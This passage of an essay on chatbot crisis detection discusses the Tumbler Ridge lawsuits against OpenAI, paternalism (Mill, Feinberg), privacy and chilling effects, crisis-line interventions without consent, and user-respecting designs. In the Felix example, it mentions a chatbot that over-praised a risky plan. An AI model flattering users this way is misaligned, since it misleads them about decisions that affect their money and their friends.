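The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could change the legal position in the United States. By November 2026, victims' families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia had filed 41 of them. OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where it said most of the witnesses and records were (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The families replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the shooter's account was in California, and that the province's rules could leave some of them with very little compensation.

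On November 18, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss all 41 cases. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. The free-speech argument applies better to the claim that ChatGPT's answers encouraged the shooter than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, since a phone call would not have restricted what ChatGPT could say. If the judge finds that OpenAI had no duty, reporting threats will remain voluntary for the company under current law. If the cases go ahead, the families' lawyers can seek the messages and the reviewers' notes, which would show how clear the danger was in June 2025.

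## Autonomy, privacy and consent

Even if a detector never made a mistake, a company would still have to decide what it may do to an adult who hasn't asked for help. If a user threatens someone else, the company can justify intervening as protecting that person, but it needs a different justification when only the user is at risk.

### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines the term as limiting a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent and solely for their benefit. Alerting Ruth's sister against Ruth's wishes is paternalistic, but showing Ruth a crisis line isn't, because she can ignore it. Refusing to write Felix's appeal isn't paternalistic either if the reason is to protect his friends' savings.

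The best-known test case comes from *On Liberty* (1859) by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that anyone could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". Pomona College's *Paternalism*, a course handout, also quotes the limit Mill added. If the bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, only the traveller can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, so other people may warn him but not hold him back, unless he is a child or delirious.

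Mill's *On Liberty* allows forcibly stopping someone from crossing an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them. A chatbot almost always has time to give a warning, so this argument rarely applies to it. Mill also held that when harm is a risk and not a certainty, a competent adult should only be warned. A detector's score is only a probability, so it can show at most that there is a risk.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made the test more exact. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes Feinberg's principle that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it has to step in temporarily to find out whether it is. This position, called soft paternalism, protects people from choices that aren't truly theirs, for example because they are misinformed or delirious. Hard paternalism also allows overriding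 informed, voluntary choices. A soft paternalist would let the traveller cross if he knew the bridge was broken and still wanted to go.

Feinberg was writing about the state, which can lock people up. A company that declines a task has much less power over an adult, who can try another chatbot. When a company calls the police, however, it is using the state's power.

### Competence, mania and other people's money

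Owen may be competent. If so, a soft paternalist would make sure he knew the odds and how long a loss would take to repay, and then leave the decision to him. If he believes that a run of losses makes a win more likely, the chatbot can correct him, because he is wrong about how to get what he wants. If he values the thrill more than the money, there is no error to correct. But if he has already decided to stop gambling and can't, helping him stop would support his own decision.

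Ines has slept three hours a night since Sunday and wants to remortgage her flat to open a chain of shops. She may be manic. She could lose her confidence within a fortnight and still have decades of mortgage payments ahead. Feinberg's principle supports a delay to find out whether the choice is really hers. The chatbot could hold off on the application tonight, explain why, and suggest that she go over the plan with someone who knows her well. If she still wants the shops once she has rested and seen the figures, a soft paternalist would respect that. A diagnosis of bipolar disorder wouldn't show that she is unable to make this decision, because people with the disorder can make competent decisions, especially between episodes.

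Felix's resignation is his own decision. The debate over paternalism doesn't cover his appeal to his friends, because that puts their money at risk. But he believes in the plan partly because the chatbot praised it. The chatbot wouldn't override his choice by admitting that its praise was too strong, because he needs to know that to make an informed choice.

Ruth's case is the hardest, because soft and hard paternalists disagree about whether anyone may stop a voluntary suicide. The Stanford entry describes an argument both could accept. People know they are prone to depression, so they would all agree in advance to short interventions to find out whether a suicidal person is depressed and to try to treat it. This argument supports asking Ruth directly and encouraging her to wait. It supports a police visit or a forced hospital stay much less strongly, because many people fear these and might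 not agree to them.

Soft and hard paternalists would both want a chatbot to start by asking, warning and slowing down. They would disagree only after someone had established that the user's choice was informed and voluntary, which a chatbot can't do reliably from text.

### The privacy argument

Even a gentle response depends on software that examines what people write. The argument against this has three premises:

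1. To find the few users in danger, a company has to scan everyone's conversations.
2. People who know about the scanning disclose less.
3. People in danger therefore lose a place to talk.

If all three are true, detection may harm the people it is meant to protect.

The first is almost a matter of definition. In the example of a million users, software that looks for the 1,500 in danger also has to process the messages of the other 998,500. How much privacy those users lose depends on what the company does next. A probe that calculates a score and discards it adds little to what the chat model already does with the text, while storing a note or having a person read the messages adds much more.

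Chatbot conversations already have little protection. Christakis (2026) writes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that chatbots feel private but aren't governed by anything like professional secrecy. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that American health privacy law doesn't cover these conversations and that courts can subpoena them.

Surveys of chatbot users give the second premise mixed support. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and they tended to doubt that the conversations would stay private. Yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third their finances. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) studied people who used chatbots for mental health support. Most were unsure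 what happened to their information, but none wanted to stop, and several felt they had nowhere else to turn.

Some users may confide in chatbots because they don't know who could see the conversation. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026) reports that only 25% of people surveyed knew the government can subpoena AI chats. According to PPC Land (2026), the sample was 1,944 American adults, and 32% of the AI users among them had told a chatbot something they kept from people close to them. DuckDuckGo markets itself as a privacy company, so it benefits from results like these.

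In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), about half of students said they weren't comfortable expressing their true thoughts online when they knew they were being monitored. But people who feel uncomfortable don't necessarily write less, and Daoust Braun et al. (2026) note that the measured effects of surveillance on behaviour tend to be small. The effect also depends on who is watching. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, government surveillance and legal notices sent to the person had the greatest effect on what people did online. Reports to the police may therefore silence more users than a crisis banner does.

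The evidence is strongest for suicidal thoughts. In a study cited by *When the clinician becomes the manager*, 70% of therapy clients who had hidden such thoughts said they feared the practical consequences of disclosure, mainly involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would have been more open if that threat were smaller. Patients in *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness* worried that their doctor would contact relatives or other services without asking them.

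People who do disclose suicidal thoughts may leave out the most urgent part. One participant in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, told a therapist about the thoughts but not about the intent and plan. A detector given only those words would underestimate the danger. The study's participants were talking to professionals who could have them hospitalized, so users may be less guarded with a chatbot. That could change if they hear that someone's chats led to a police visit.

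The third premise is that the lost conversations would have helped. In Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 24% of users said they had turned to a chatbot because they were uncomfortable discussing their mental health with friends or family, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. These are users' own impressions. A chatbot can also keep someone from confiding in other people, and Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes this happened to her daughter.

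*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns what they wanted from a chatbot. They preferred that it acknowledge what they had said and then offer standard crisis resources, rather than immediately transfer them to a person. Opinions on immediate transfer were polarized, and it appealed least to the group that might need it most.

A simple calculation shows how much silence would cancel out the benefit of detection. Let s be the detector's sensitivity and d the share of people in danger who stop confiding in the chatbot because of it. Let b be the average benefit to someone the detector flags, and c the average harm to someone who goes silent. Detection then does more good than harm to people in danger when:

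s × (1 − d) × b > d × c

Solving for d gives the limit:

d < (s × b) / (s × b + c)

If detection has a sensitivity of 80% and a flag does as much good as silence does harm, detection is worthwhile unless more than 44% of people in danger go silent. If a flag does only a tenth as much good as silence does harm, the limit falls to 7%. This calculation leaves out false alarms, and the actual benefit of a flag, harm of silence and share of people who go silent are unknown. But a company that chooses responses people don't fear can both reduce the silence and increase the benefit.

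### Help sent without consent

American crisis lines have long sent help to people who haven't agreed to it. Counsellors on the 988 Lifeline must contact emergency services as a last resort if a caller at imminent risk can't or won't take steps to stay safe, or if a suicide attempt is already under way. In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, Drapeau (2024) analysed nearly two million calls from 2019 to 2023 for the organization that runs the line. Counsellors judged 66,209 callers to be at imminent risk. They sent emergency services to 25.3% of these callers with their agreement and to 24.8% without it. In another 8.4%, responders couldn't find the person.

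Fewer than 1% of all calls therefore led to help without consent. Yet Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 adults in which 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement, and 40% worried about being forced to go to hospital. People who have these fears may never call.

Crisis centres also differed in how often they sent emergency services. In a sample of calls from 2007, one centre did so on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Some of the gap may reflect how ill the callers were, but a caller's chance of a police visit probably depended partly on which centre answered.

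It is hard to tell how these interventions turn out. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. But counsellors didn't invite callers to take part if they needed emergency services, so these results don't cover people who got help against their will.

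*The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024) draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through a mental health crisis. It describes police violence, forced hospitalization and lasting psychological harm, and calls for an end to interventions without consent. The report is a work of advocacy, and one of its funders, Trans Lifeline, runs a peer-support line that never calls the authorities without the caller's agreement. Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* says that countless callers wouldn't discuss even everyday matters without that promise.

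Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Drapeau describes a study from 2003 and 2004 in which researchers monitored crisis calls that included 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in only six cases, and in ten they started no rescue. In response, the Lifeline wrote its guidelines for callers at imminent risk.

None of these studies compares people who got help against their will with similar people who didn't, so they can't show whether helping people against their will saves lives overall. But the 988 figures show that many people at imminent risk accept help when someone asks them. A chatbot should therefore ask Ruth what help she would accept before anyone acts without her agreement.

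### What a company owes once it has seen the danger

A company can't escape responsibility by choosing not to look for high-stakes conversations. Unlike a phone network, which carries calls without listening, its chat model processes every message in order to answer it. If Ruth writes that she intends to die tonight and the chatbot replies, the company can hardly claim it had no way of knowing. Removing the detector would leave Ruth in the same danger and make the company less likely to notice.

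This is a good answer to the objection that scanning is itself an intrusion, but it doesn't address the worry that people will stop talking. Knowing about a danger gives the company a reason to respond, which it can often do within the conversation, but not necessarily a right to tell anyone else. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that chatbots designed to avoid liability by refusing to engage with people in crisis miss an opportunity to help them. Several of its authors have worked for Microsoft, which sells chatbots, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

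Users seem to accept safety rules in principle. Rutgers Health's *Researchers Find New Jerseyans Want Regulations Around AI and Mental Health* describes a poll of 1,568 New Jersey adults, nearly six in ten of whom supported regulating how chatbots respond to people seeking mental health advice. Among those who had used AI for such advice, support was nearly three-quarters. The results don't show whether the same people would accept monitoring or reports to the police.

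### The backlash of 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed in a post about mental health that it might tell the police about users who threatened others. Al-Sibai collected the reactions in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Many people said that armed police often make a mental health crisis worse. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would stop someone from impersonating an enemy in a chat to send the police to their home. A public defender was concerned about lawyers, who often write about crimes for work. The policy also seemed to conflict with Sam Altman's recent call for ChatGPT conversations to have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. But Ari Cohn, of the free-speech group FIRE, thought that people who had blamed OpenAI for harm to unwell users were now getting the guardrails they had asked for.

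Other critics expected the monitoring to expand under public and government pressure. OpenAI has since broadened its criteria for reporting threats against other people, but it isn't known to report self-harm to the police.

A month after the disclosure, users noticed that ChatGPT was moving emotional conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system chose a model for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (Willison, 2025). The Decoder reports that OpenAI had first described the feature as a safeguard for "acute distress", but that Turley said it covered sensitive and emotional topics in general. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes the anger of people who had paid to use a particular model. According to Samaa TV, they couldn't turn the feature off and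 got no clear notice of a switch.

A soft paternalist could defend briefly switching models for someone in acute distress, who may not be thinking clearly. Doing so silently is harder to defend, because users can't object to a change they don't know about. It is also harder to justify switching models in emotional conversations generally, since someone grieving for a parent may be very emotional and still able to choose which model to talk to. The complaints don't show that the other model gave worse help, or how many users were angry.

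Some users experienced the safeguards themselves as a loss. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o, the model many of them preferred, on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some of them felt that its successor was less warm, partly because its guardrails discouraged close relationships with the chatbot. OpenAI treats heightened attachment as a possible sign of trouble, but these users saw their attachment as a relationship they had chosen. If they understood what they were attached to and didn't neglect the rest of their lives for it, only a hard paternalist would have grounds to intervene for their own good.

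### Designs that leave users a choice

The simplest way to respect a person's choice is to ask them at the time. Saltz and Leibowicz describe "warm handoffs", in which a provider connects a patient directly to the next source of care, and cite research that found these significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A chatbot could offer to connect Ruth to a crisis line instead of only giving her the number. Many people will refuse, however. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) notes that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide call it. If Ruth refuses, the chatbot can keep talking with her and ask whether she would accept something else, such as a message to a friend.

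Telling users about a flag lets them correct a misunderstanding. It could also make people more willing to talk, because uncertainty about the rules can itself deter them. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a counsellor at a university in another state because they didn't know that state's reporting laws. CrisisCrowd, which surveyed crisis counsellors in 2023, recommends national rules on when crisis lines call 911, so that callers know what to expect. It also recommends training counsellors in how to tell callers about an involuntary intervention. But telling users about a flag can also reduce safety, because some will stop writing or deny everything once they learn of it. Someone planning an attack might hurry it or hide the evidence, so a company may have to avoid telling the user in those cases.

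Consent given in advance, as with Trusted Contact, rests on what this person agreed to rather than what everyone supposedly would. It would suit Ines especially well if she had been manic before and knew the signs. While well, she could instruct the chatbot that if she mentioned three nights of very little sleep, it should message her brother and not draft loan applications. But she might cancel the instruction while she is ill. If the cancellation takes effect immediately, she loses the protection when she needs it. A week's delay would bind her to a decision she now rejects, and she may have good reason to keep her brother away. A delay of a day or two would reduce both risks without removing either.

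Settings for adults could let a novelist turn off crisis banners, or let any user refuse to be moved to another model. But people at risk may be the most likely to turn protection off. Suppose 1,500 users are in danger, and 30% of them switch off detection, compared with 5% of all users. A detector with 80% sensitivity would find 840 of the people in danger instead of 1,200. A company could limit the loss by letting adults turn off hand-offs and model switching, but not the chatbot's own questions about suicide.

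The default matters too, because many people never change it. The Stanford entry gives the example of pensions, where more employees save when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out. Having hand-offs on by default would protect more people, but it would also include some who would have refused if asked.

An appeal lets a user challenge a ban, a paused account or a mistaken safety note. It comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as a police visit. Appeals also take reviewers away from new flags, and a dangerous user with a convincing story may get an account back.

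Deleting flags and notes soon after they have served their purpose prevents an old crisis from affecting how the system treats someone who has recovered. It also leaves less data for a court to demand or a thief to steal. But the company loses evidence that builds up slowly. OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the shooting, so a company that deleted every flag after 30 days would have had no record to compare with later signs. Deletion can also defeat an appeal, because the reviewer needs the original conversation to reconsider the decision. A company could delete notes about suicide risk after a few weeks, since that risk can change quickly, and keep records of threats that a reviewer judged serious for longer. It could also let users ask it to preserve a conversation while they appeal.
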